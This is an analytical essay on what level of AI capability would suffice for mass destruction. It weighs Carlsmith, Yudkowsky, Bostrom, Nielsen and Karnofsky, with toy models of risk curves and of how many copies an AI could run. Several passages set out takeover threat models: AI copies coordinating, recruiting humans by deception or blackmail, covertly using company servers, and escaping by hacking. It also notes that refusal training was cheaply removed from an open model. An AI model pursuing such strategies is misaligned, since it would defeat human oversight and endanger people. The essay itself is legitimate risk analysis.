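The graded claim also assumes that the world stays the same while capability rises. Carlsmith notes that an AI's success in seeking power depends on the opposition it meets as well as its own capability, and that the future world will probably be better at detecting and resisting dangerous AI than the world of 2021 was. T may therefore rise as AI improves. If T rose faster than AI capability, each new generation of AI would be less likely to succeed than the one before, even though p(c) rises with c at any given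 moment.

### What the main proponents rely on

Carlsmith relies on something close to the graded claim. In his opening premise, an AI has the relevant capability if it "outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power in today's world. He says he deliberately set this standard low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening, even collectively. In a footnote, he adds that he has yet to hear of "a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient" for danger, and doubts that one exists.

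In place of a threshold he gives each of his six premises a probability, conditional on the earlier ones.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant AI systems by 2070 | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
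| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, Carlsmith's original estimate. The sufficiency premise is mostly in the fifth row. He goes no higher than 40 percent there because a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from disempowering everybody. But he also thinks a world that had reached that level of damage would be in serious trouble.

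A reader who doubts that intelligence brings so much power can change the 40 percent. At 10 percent, the total falls to about 1.3 percent. At 100 percent, it rises only to about 13 percent, because the other premises might still be false. The 40 percent isn't quite p(c) for a named level of AI, because it is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage, which would itself be evidence that they were very capable.

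Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make stronger claims in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call AI superhuman if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individual people at solving problems and working out what is true, and superintelligent if it vastly outstrips human intelligence. They write that "superintelligence is plausibly overkill" and that AI doesn't need to be that smart to cause human extinction. The book's takeover scenario begins with AIs that are only slightly smarter than people.

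They are claiming that superintelligence would be enough but isn't necessary. The first claim is hard to deny on their definition, which assumes that no individual or real-world group of people could compete with a superintelligence in any practically important domain. As with the "extremely powerful" systems in *AI Survival Stories*, the burden is then to show that people could build one. Their definition doesn't support the claim that something weaker would also be enough, so they are right to say only that it "plausibly" would be.

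Yudkowsky and Soares also say that their case doesn't rest on any elaborate theory of intelligence. They write that we can see a truck coming toward us without a detailed model of what is inside it. This is a fair defence against the demand for an exact bar. But we know from experience what trucks do to people, while critics dispute how much harm a very intelligent AI could do.

Yudkowsky had earlier claimed that some level of intelligence would be enough, without specifying the level, in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes in an edited version. He writes that a system "with sufficiently high cognitive powers" would not find it hard to reach "overpowering capabilities" once it had a reasonably good channel for affecting the world.

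He is more specific about what he calls a "dangerous" level of intelligence, which he describes by what a system could do. One example is an AI that could design a working nanosystem (a system of microscopic machines), get onto the internet without permission, and pay somebody to put the ingredients together. Another is an AI that could hack into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. He thinks any item on his list would be enough, so the list is in effect a set of dangerous ability profiles and doesn't require measuring intelligence on a scale.

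Yudkowsky has answered the complaint that he never says what "enough" means. But he also predicts with near certainty that an AI at this level whose goals conflict with ours would kill everyone. His argument is therefore much more vulnerable than Carlsmith's to doubts about where the bar is. If nanosystems were far harder to build than he expects, several items on his list would require much more intelligence or be impossible.

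*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* predicts ruin within years of AI becoming able to do science. It says people expect ruin because of "a probabilistic update based on many lines of evidence", and it doesn't present the case as a proof. A case of this kind doesn't logically need to specify a level of intelligence that is enough for mass destruction, but its evidence has to be strong enough to justify the confidence in its prediction.

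### Can anyone put numbers on the curve?

All the numbers in the example are invented, and changing the mean of T from 100 to 145 would have cut the risk at c = 100 from 2.5 percent to less than one in ten thousand. If nobody can measure the curve, it is unclear what would stop people from choosing one that gives the answer they want.

Narayanan and Kapoor press this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter. They compare AI with asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, so they can extrapolate to how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests also help scientists calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests around the world, which gives them something like a measured T. AI has no comparable past events to count and no reliable theory to calculate from.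 The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but the estimate would describe today's technology and not the future systems people worry about.

That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, gave 0.38 percent. We can't find out who is right by checking their records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that he never gives an event less than a 1 percent chance. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably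 that the rival was worse.

Carlsmith's own uncertainty supports them. He says that assigning low and high probabilities to his premises gives overall probabilities from about 1 to 40 percent, and that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

I think this objection works against anyone who presents a precise p(doom) as a finding, but it does not show that the curve is low. If we can't tell whether the risk is 1 percent or one in a million, we have reason to distrust both numbers, and a critic who feels safe is relying on something like the second. Aryeh Englander made this point in a comment on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, asking whether uncertainty also counts against low estimates.

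Lohn shows that a single probability can obscure what people disagree about. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1 percent, a 250-fold difference. Lohn splits each view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance, which together add up to one. The probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the sum of the evidence for and against. Both groups could put the evidence for catastrophe at 0.0005 and still reach their two probabilities, if the sceptics put the evidence against at 0.4995 and the worried group put it at 0.0015. They would then disagree only about the strength of the case against catastrophe, which includes arguments for a low ceiling. Lohn admits that his figures, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

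People still have to decide what to do, and they can often do so without an exact probability. A risk modeller commenting on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter suggested first working out how high the risk would have to be to change the decision. Suppose, to invent some numbers again, that a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that costs 1,000. The precaution is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2 percent. The median superforecaster's and the median AI expert's estimates differ by a factor of eight, but both are above that threshold, so both people should approve. If the precaution cost 50 units, the threshold would be 10 percent, and both should refuse.

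Such a decision should be based on the average of the possible risks, weighted by how likely each one is, rather than on the most likely value alone. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates a risk of about 1.6 percent from out-of-control AI but puts more emphasis on the finding that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. But suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true risk is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The risk is probably tiny, but the overall chance of catastrophe is about 2 percent, and someone who has to decide before learning the true risk should use the 2 percent.

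This way of deciding fails if the stakes are unlimited. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any curve above zero justifies any precaution, and evidence about T no longer matters. Proponents of the graded claim can avoid this problem by giving reasons to think the probability is substantial, as they already claim.

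Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions has to justify their estimates of the risk. They favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Englander accepted such policies but thought they should also work if the risk is high. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say it needs a stronger justification than a response to demonstrated harm. They would rather invest in measures such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which help wherever the danger comes from.

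Narayanan and Kapoor's rule about who bears the burden of justification is a principle of democratic government, and it isn't evidence about how probable catastrophe is at any level of intelligence. The rule applies only to the state. They don't object to private decision makers using forecasts of existential risk, so a company deciding whether to release its next model could act on a rough guess that would not be enough to justify a law.

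## How the intelligence needed depends on technology and access

Yudkowsky half-jokingly proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The name refers to Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady pace.

The intelligence needed to cause a catastrophe depends on the actor and the state of the world, so it can fall even if the actor gets no smarter. An AI that could not cause a catastrophe today might be able to in ten years, without any improvement, because the world around it had changed.

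### Moore's Law of Mad Science

The first statement of the law is hard to date. People were discussing the law online by October 2015, and *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, a post on a futurist's website, loosely dates its first statement to nearly twenty years after 1996. A 2006 draft of Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* contains a related idea. Yudkowsky says that the minimum understanding researchers need to build AI falls as hardware improves, and he suggests asking about that minimum instead of the more common question of how much computing power AI requires. His extreme case is natural selection, which produced human intelligence with no understanding, through an enormous amount of trial and error. He fears that people who build an AI they don't understand will build one that kills them, so in his view better hardware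 also reduces the understanding needed to destroy the world.

Taken literally, the law describes a straight line:

T = T₀ − t / 1.5

T is the level of intelligence needed for mass destruction, T₀ is that level today, and t is the number of years from now. If T₀ is an IQ of 160, T will fall to 130 in 45 years and to zero in 240. At that rate, T would have been above 800 a thousand years ago, which is meaningless because the IQ scale is designed to compare people with one another.

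*open problems in the law of mad science*, a forum post, takes the law seriously as a warning but calls it vague. It restates the law as a drop of x points every y years and asks what determines x and y. These can hardly have stayed the same throughout history, since technology changed at a different rate for the eleventh-century scientist Alhazen than for Claude Shannon, the twentieth-century founder of information theory. The post guesses that the rate depends mostly on economic growth and asks whether population also matters, but it doesn't offer a formula.

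So we can ignore the law's numbers and consider only its claim that the intelligence needed for mass destruction tends to fall. To assess that claim, we need to know what the required level depends on.

### Four inputs

We can write the necessary level as a function:

T = f(outcome, technology, resources, defences)

A simple model shows how the inputs combine. An actor usually has several possible routes to an outcome, and each route has several steps. If we ignore luck, a route demands as much skill as its hardest step, and the actor can choose the least demanding route:

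T = min over routes of (max over steps of the skill required)

A more ambitious outcome adds steps. New technology opens new routes to the outcome or makes steps easier. Resources let an actor skip steps that others would have to complete. Defences add steps or make existing ones harder.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. One person in that world could easily destroy a city. But Bostrom thinks it would still be very hard for that person to destroy civilisation single-handedly, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities without being caught.

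The intelligence an AI would need depends partly on the technology that already exists. In an earlier version of Yudkowsky's nanosystem example, from his 2006 draft, an AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and gets somebody to mix the vials that arrive, by paying or tricking them. The proteins form a crude nanosystem, which the AI uses to build better ones. To take this route in 1906, an equally intelligent AI would first have had to invent molecular biology and the laboratories. Working out how proteins fold has become much easier since 2006, because anyone can now use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But designing proteins that assemble into a useful machine may be far harder than predicting the shape of one, and if that is the hardest step, AlphaFold has done little to reduce the intelligence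 the whole route requires.

Nuclear weapons show how much access to materials matters. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of them, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he didn't want to describe it. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Michael Nielsen, 2023) retells the story and adds that a physicist who read the interview went on to work out a design. The skill needed to design a crude bomb had fallen from that of the best physicists alive to that of one interested reader. But a design is useless without plutonium, and there is no known easy way to make it. So the skill needed to have a bomb fell a great deal for anyone who already had plutonium, but barely changed for everyone else.

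Defences can weaken without anybody attacking them. Nielsen points out that whether a pathogen can start a pandemic depends partly on whether people's immune systems can already make antibodies against it, which is an accident of history rather than a law of physics. For example, countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination after eradicating the disease, so most people under 40 have no protection, and the virus would now spread through a far more vulnerable population than in 1970.

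On this model, the intelligence needed for mass destruction should fall in jumps rather than steadily, because it falls only when someone removes the hardest step. Years of progress on the easier steps would not lower it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent. He also points out that people cannot undo an invention.

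His bomb made of glass, metal and a battery is an example of a black ball. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose he had also realised that anyone could set one off with household materials. He could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics, physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists in other countries would discover it independently. At first the discovery would take a genius, but soon any inventive science student could make it. After several cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all the glass.

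The hypothesis generalises from this story. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
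- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly when national security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This is mass destruction but falls well short of extinction.

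The third feature explains why a drop in the intelligence needed matters. Suppose there are 8 billion people, IQ follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and one person in a million would destroy a city if they could. Suppose also that these people lack only the intelligence to do it, and that willingness doesn't depend on intelligence.

| IQ needed to destroy a city | People who have it | Expected number who are also willing |
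|---|---|---|
| 160 | 250,000 | 0.25 |
| 145 | 11 million | 11 |
| 130 | 180 million | 180 |

At Yudkowsky's pace, a world that would probably see no attack would have about 180 potential attackers 45 years later, even if nobody's motives changed.

A civilisation can survive fewer attackers if each one does more damage. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who can build one small, bulky nuclear bomb with a year's work. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the team could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

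Unlike Bostrom's hypothesis, Yudkowsky's law claims that the intelligence needed for mass destruction is already falling. *open problems in the law of mad science* describes the hypothesis as asking what would happen if nuclear weapons cost a dollar and fitted in a pocket, while the law adds that their price and size are dropping. Bostrom could be right even if the intelligence needed stays the same for a century and then falls suddenly. The law could also hold for a while even if the hypothesis is wrong, if the intelligence needed stops falling before many people have enough. The law is also unconditional, whereas Bostrom's prediction applies only if policing and global governance remain weak.

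Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it isn't. His "easy nukes" scenario can't settle the matter, because nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. A commenter on the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* objects that his urn metaphor makes disaster look inevitable, as though anyone who keeps drawing must eventually draw the black ball, but accepts that Bostrom isn't saying this. People have some influence over which technologies they develop first, and a technology that would devastate an unprepared world may do little harm in a prepared one.

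### Nielsen's argument from dangerous knowledge

In his 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen applies the hypothesis to AI. He assumes that people have built artificial superintelligence (ASI) and argues that the danger comes from the power it confers, whether people or out-of-control machines use it. An ASI that speeds up science might find what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology, easy to make and use, that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of people. Without AI, people might have taken centuries to discover such a recipe, or might never have discovered it.

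Nielsen develops the argument through a doomsday cultist who asks an ASI to design a highly contagious and lethal virus and to help release it. He argues that training systems to refuse wouldn't reliably prevent this, because some developers won't want to do it and other people can undo it. He cites a 2023 experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars modifying an openly released model to make it far more helpful to somebody seeking pandemic pathogens. The experiment shows that refusals could be removed cheaply from that model, but not that the model contained enough knowledge to be dangerous.

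Another reply is that such a virus may be impossible. Nielsen concedes that nobody knows. But each property the cultist asks for exists in some known virus, and Nielsen thinks there is a considerable chance that somebody could combine them.

Nielsen argues in his 2023 notes that an easy way to destroy everything could exist even though no accident has triggered it, because accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one, and a warning about a planet-wide fire would sound absurd to them. But once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one with a spark and a little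 oxygen.

"Enough for mass destruction" can mean enough intelligence to discover a recipe for it or enough to follow one, and Nielsen's argument separates the two. In Bostrom's story, Szilard needs genius, but the students who come after him don't. If an AI finds a recipe for ruin and the recipe gets out, everyone needs less intelligence to cause ruin, even if the AI is later switched off. Superintelligence might therefore be necessary to discover a way to destroy humanity even if ordinary intelligence is enough to carry it out.

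This is why Nielsen thinks sceptics who find a rogue AI implausible are wrong to stop worrying. He makes a good case that their scepticism doesn't settle the matter. But his whole argument depends on recipes for ruin existing, and he admits he can't prove they do. In a footnote, he describes a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects, who thinks a vulnerable world is extremely unlikely. Neither could prove their view, and Nielsen attributes their disagreement to their different backgrounds.

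He also concludes, more contentiously, that research on making AI do what its developers want may increase the danger, because it makes powerful AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development. Even if he is right about where the power comes from, this follows only if the extra speed does more harm than the extra control does good, and he doesn't try to measure either.

### Access

In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing the 149 other people on board. He needed no more skill than his job required. A stranger who wanted to do the same would have had to learn to fly, get past airport security and break through a reinforced door.

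The same holds for AI. An AI that starts with only an internet connection has to acquire money, equipment and helpers before it can do much physical harm, and it may fail at any of these steps. It can skip them if people have already put it in charge of a power grid, a laboratory or a weapons programme.

A machine may need almost no intelligence to cause mass destruction if people have already built the missiles, aimed them and connected the launch controls. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand, which Nielsen describes, was far simpler than any modern chatbot, yet it was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. Nielsen mentions it to answer people who say that nobody would give a machine so much authority, and it is a good answer.

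Bostrom has a separate category for dangers that come from the incentives of actors who already have the means of mass destruction. He imagines a Cold War in which each side could easily track and destroy the other's missile submarines, so that whichever side struck first would survive. Frightened but normal leaders might then start a nuclear war. Greater intelligence would not give them more destructive power, since the two superpowers had 70,000 warheads between them at the peak, but it might help them find a way to avoid war.

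Access also makes accidents possible. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to explode with the force of 6 million tons of TNT, or 8 million at most. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The risk curve gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, so it leaves out accidents. Lower intelligence may increase the risk from accidents, because an AI that controls something dangerous might fail to notice its own mistakes.

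If people grant an AI access, it may need only enough skill to look useful. If they don't, it has to get access by hacking, fraud or persuasion, and it needs enough intelligence for whichever is harder, getting the access or using it. How much access is enough depends on the outcome. Control of one country's electricity might be enough to kill a great many people in a cold winter, but it would be far from enough to cause extinction.

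### Attack against defence

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group with money and motive can still fall far short of mass destruction. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. They bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium and ran programmes to make chemical and biological weapons. The cult's attacks killed dozens, although police found enough sarin, a nerve gas, to kill over four million people, according to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen quotes.

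A sceptic can take this as evidence that mass destruction is difficult even for a large, well-funded group. Nielsen considers Aum more competent than many other groups that wanted to bring about the apocalypse, and he worries that superintelligent AI would make such competence far more common. How much that would help such groups depends on the kind of competence. The gap between four million and a few dozen suggests that making the poison was not the hardest step, and that an AI that helped only with the chemistry would not have closed the gap.

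Defenders can intervene at any step. Controls on plutonium have kept small groups from building nuclear weapons, even though the physics is in textbooks. Bostrom suggests similar controls for biology. Staff in some laboratories would undergo background checks, and a few closely monitored companies would make DNA as a service, instead of anybody being able to buy a machine that makes it. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks would help later, by giving people more time to respond.

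The formula for T implies that closing one route raises the intelligence needed only to the level required by the next easiest route, because the attacker can choose the easiest one available. Defences are therefore most valuable at steps that many routes share. Controlling DNA synthesis is attractive for this reason, since anyone who wants to build a new virus has to obtain the DNA.

Governments can try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Yudkowsky argued in a 2006 draft that AI itself has no ingredient as easy to control, because computer chips were already in wristwatches and dishwashers. He compared this to a world in which cars and ships had been running on enriched uranium before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The comparison fits less well now, since the most capable AI systems require huge data centres full of specialised chips,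 and data centres of that size are hard to hide. It still fits models that developers have released for anyone to download.

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply to his cultist example is that humanity will stop the cultist by other means. Governments can control the equipment, companies can screen orders, and police and intelligence agencies can watch for suspicious groups, all with help from superintelligent AI. People have usually handled new technology by fixing problems as they arise, and Nielsen expects this to keep working in the short term, but he questions whether institutions can adapt if capability suddenly jumps. He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff and an expert in explosives, who insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

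Leahy shows that experts can miss a jump, but not that defence must fail after one. Nielsen adds that some simple weapons are very hard to defend against, and that nothing guarantees a defence for every attack. Nuclear weapons are also very hard to defend against, and people have lived with them since 1945 mostly through deterrence and control of materials. Deterrence would have little effect on a cult that wanted to die, so stopping one would depend almost entirely on controls and detection.

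Bostrom's remedy for the worst cases is much more drastic. If a technology let any individual kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, he thinks only constant worldwide surveillance could prevent such killings. In some versions of this scenario, the surveillance would have to be in place before the technology was invented. He also favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the defences arrive first. This would restrict liberty far less, but somebody would have to recognise the dangerous technology in advance.

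### Has the bar been falling?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that it is getting easier for small groups to do great damage. In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he notes that many people in the technology world make this claim about guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes or computer hacking, but says he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing such a trend for any of them.

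Hanson quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than one could 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who studies global catastrophes. Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' lethality and found that it had risen faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were only as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

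Nielsen's cost figures help explain how weapons can become so powerful without becoming available. The Manhattan Project cost more than 20 billion of today's dollars. Decades later, by one estimate, the United States was paying about 8,000 dollars for each thousand tons of explosive force in a large hydrogen bomb, less than the same energy would cost as electricity. Only someone who has already paid for the reactors, factories and staff can build bombs that cheaply. A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that thieves don't pay for any of that, and worried about the weapons left in eastern Europe after the Soviet Union collapsed.

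So the intelligence needed for mass destruction has fallen enormously for some actors and hardly at all for others. Before 1945 no government could have destroyed a hundred cities in a day, however intelligent its leaders were. Today several could, and their leaders need not be unusually clever. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but as far as anyone knows no terrorist group or private individual has ever had one. Yudkowsky's law, if anything, understates the drop for powerful states in the twentieth century, but there is little sign that it holds for lone attackers.

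The flat record of damage by small actors is evidence against the law, but weaker evidence about the future. Hanson wrote in 2018, before AI could help anyone much with planning or laboratory work. If the intelligence needed falls in jumps, the record would look flat until a jump came. The damage people have done is also a poor measure of the damage they could do, since most people who could kill on a large scale never try. Nielsen's talk, given more than six years after Hanson's post, doesn't contain the data series Hanson asked for. It relies on examples, including a group of scientists who abandoned their work on mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules, after concluding that immune systems might fail to recognise them.

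A useful data series would track the hardest remaining step on each route to mass destruction. For nuclear weapons, it would record the smallest team and budget that could produce the plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb. For a pathogen, the hardest step might be the practical laboratory work, and controlled trials can test whether AI helps novices do it better. If the price of DNA fell by 90 percent but the laboratory work stayed as hard as before, the intelligence needed would not fall.

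## Numbers, speed and human direction as substitutes for intelligence

An AI that isn't clever enough to cause a catastrophe alone might still manage it if a million copies worked together, if it thought a hundred times as fast as a person, or if a person did the parts it couldn't do. How much each of these helps depends on the task. For example, a million copies can search a million computers for a weak password, but extra copies don't help when a task needs an idea that none of them could have.

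### Karnofsky's population of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity, by which he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

His argument relies on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Once a developer has trained the first human-level system, it can use the same computing power to run copies. Karnofsky calculates how many:

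1. Training the system takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic).
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years.

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

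A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. If the hardware allowed it, the same computing power would run 3 million copies for a year at a hundred times human speed. Each copy could do a century's worth of planning in that year, and in a cyberattack the copies could act before anyone had read the first alert. But bacteria in a laboratory would grow no faster, and equipment shipments would take just as long.

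Karnofsky assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036, as a single system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He adapts his figures from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such a system would need. He says the report's central estimates would give even more copies. He also assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason" and leaves the question of why to other essays, so he is defending only the sufficiency premise.

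### How many copies today's ratio would allow

For today's language models, two rules of thumb give a rough ratio of training cost to running cost. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token it writes. If the model has N parameters and learns from D tokens, then

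training cost ÷ cost of writing one token = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D.

The size of the model cancels out, and the training budget would pay for three tokens of output for every token of training data.

In 2025, several developers of openly released models reported training on between 15 and 40 trillion tokens. The compute needed to train a model on 30 trillion tokens could generate about 90 trillion tokens of output. A copy writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so the same compute could run about 57,000 copies for a year. That is as many as the workforce of a large company, but about 5,000 times fewer than Karnofsky's population. By these rules of thumb, a developer could run a population as large as his on the training compute only if the model had been trained on about 5,000 times more data, assuming the copies wrote at the same speed.

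This estimate is very rough, and the laboratories with the most capable models in 2026 rarely publish the figures that would improve it. Developers now also train models by having them practise on tasks, which increases the computing power used in training and so the number of copies that the same amount of computing power could run. But models also write much more private reasoning before they answer, so each copy gets less done per token. A company that trained its model in three months could run four times as many copies over a year on the same machines.

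If the first human-level AI has a ratio like today's, Karnofsky's argument depends less on how many copies there are at first and more on how well they can earn money and acquire hardware. That would take time and give people chances to interfere. Still, 57,000 skilled workers who never sleep would be a formidable group. Aum Shinrikyo, by comparison, had a little over 10,000 recruits.

### Coordination and shared mistakes

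Numbers help an attacker only if the copies work together. Karnofsky says little about how they would do this, though a footnote suggests they could, for example, open email accounts and write to each other.

He also assumes coordination when he answers people who expect a balance of power, in which AIs belonging to many companies and governments keep one another in check. He replies that if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate, only their total number and resources matter, compared with those of humans. But suppose ten companies each run 30 million copies, and one company's copies turn on humanity. If the others stay loyal, they outnumber the attackers nine to one, even without human help. If they all join the attack, people have no AI on their side. Both cases involve 300 million copies, so we can't use the population figure to predict which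 one will happen.

The copies would also share blind spots. As with repeated attempts to start an epidemic, adding more copies helps overcome bad luck but doesn't supply an ability that every copy lacks. Shared blind spots also help defenders, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

In 1999 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. He won but found the game extremely hard. The crowd was strong partly because its members noticed different things and could follow the best suggestion, whereas 50,000 copies of one average player would mostly have suggested the same moves.

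Still, organisations of human-level minds built the world's nuclear arsenals, so enough minds of this level can do the thinking that mass destruction requires. But those organisations also had factories, uranium and the backing of a state. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could get a base by using promises, deception or blackmail to recruit human allies, who would rent property and servers for them. They might also pretend to work for a company while using its servers for their own plans.

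Keeping the number of AIs small might not prevent this. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with many computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI that hacked into enough servers to run a few copies of itself could start earning money and expand from there. But that first AI would need enough skill to escape by itself, because it couldn't rely on numbers.

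### A toy model of quantity against quality

A toy model from an online forum makes the trade-off between numbers and intelligence explicit. Rival groups of people own AIs that obey them and steal from the other groups, and the model counts everything worth stealing in coins. One side has N simple systems, each of which takes one coin per turn with probability p. The other side has a single advanced system, which takes C coins per turn with probability q. On average the simple systems take Np coins and the advanced one takes Cq, so numbers win when

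Np > Cq, or equivalently N > Cq ÷ p.

The model measures intelligence with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess, and lowers the attacker's rating when an asset is well guarded. Under the standard Elo formula, a player scores on average half the available points against an equal, one in 11 against an opponent rated 400 higher, and one in 101 against an opponent rated 800 higher.

Suppose there are 700 simple systems and one advanced system, which is rated 400 points above them and can take 100 coins at a time. Weak defences have the same rating as the advanced system, and strong defences are rated 400 points higher.

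| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Each simple system's chance of success (p) | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Average haul of 700 simple systems | 64 coins | 7 coins |
| The advanced system's chance of success (q) | 50% | 9.1% |
| Average haul of the advanced system | 50 coins | 9 coins |
| Simple systems needed to match it | 550 | 918 |

Having more systems beats having more intelligent ones when defences are weak, but not when they are strong. Better defences reduce what both sides can take, but they hurt the less intelligent side more. As defences improve further, the number of simple systems needed approaches C × 10^(gap ÷ 400), where the gap is the difference in rating. Here the limit is 1,000. It would be 10 million with a gap of 2,000 points and a trillion with a gap of 4,000. On these assumptions, greater numbers can easily make up for a small shortfall in intelligence, but the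 number needed grows exponentially with the gap.

The model leaves out running costs. If each simple system cost a tenth of a coin per turn to run, 700 of them would cost 70 coins, more than they take even from weak defences. Both sides in the model can also see everything. With hidden information, the advanced system could set complicated traps and would probably do better, although simple systems would still be useful as scouts.

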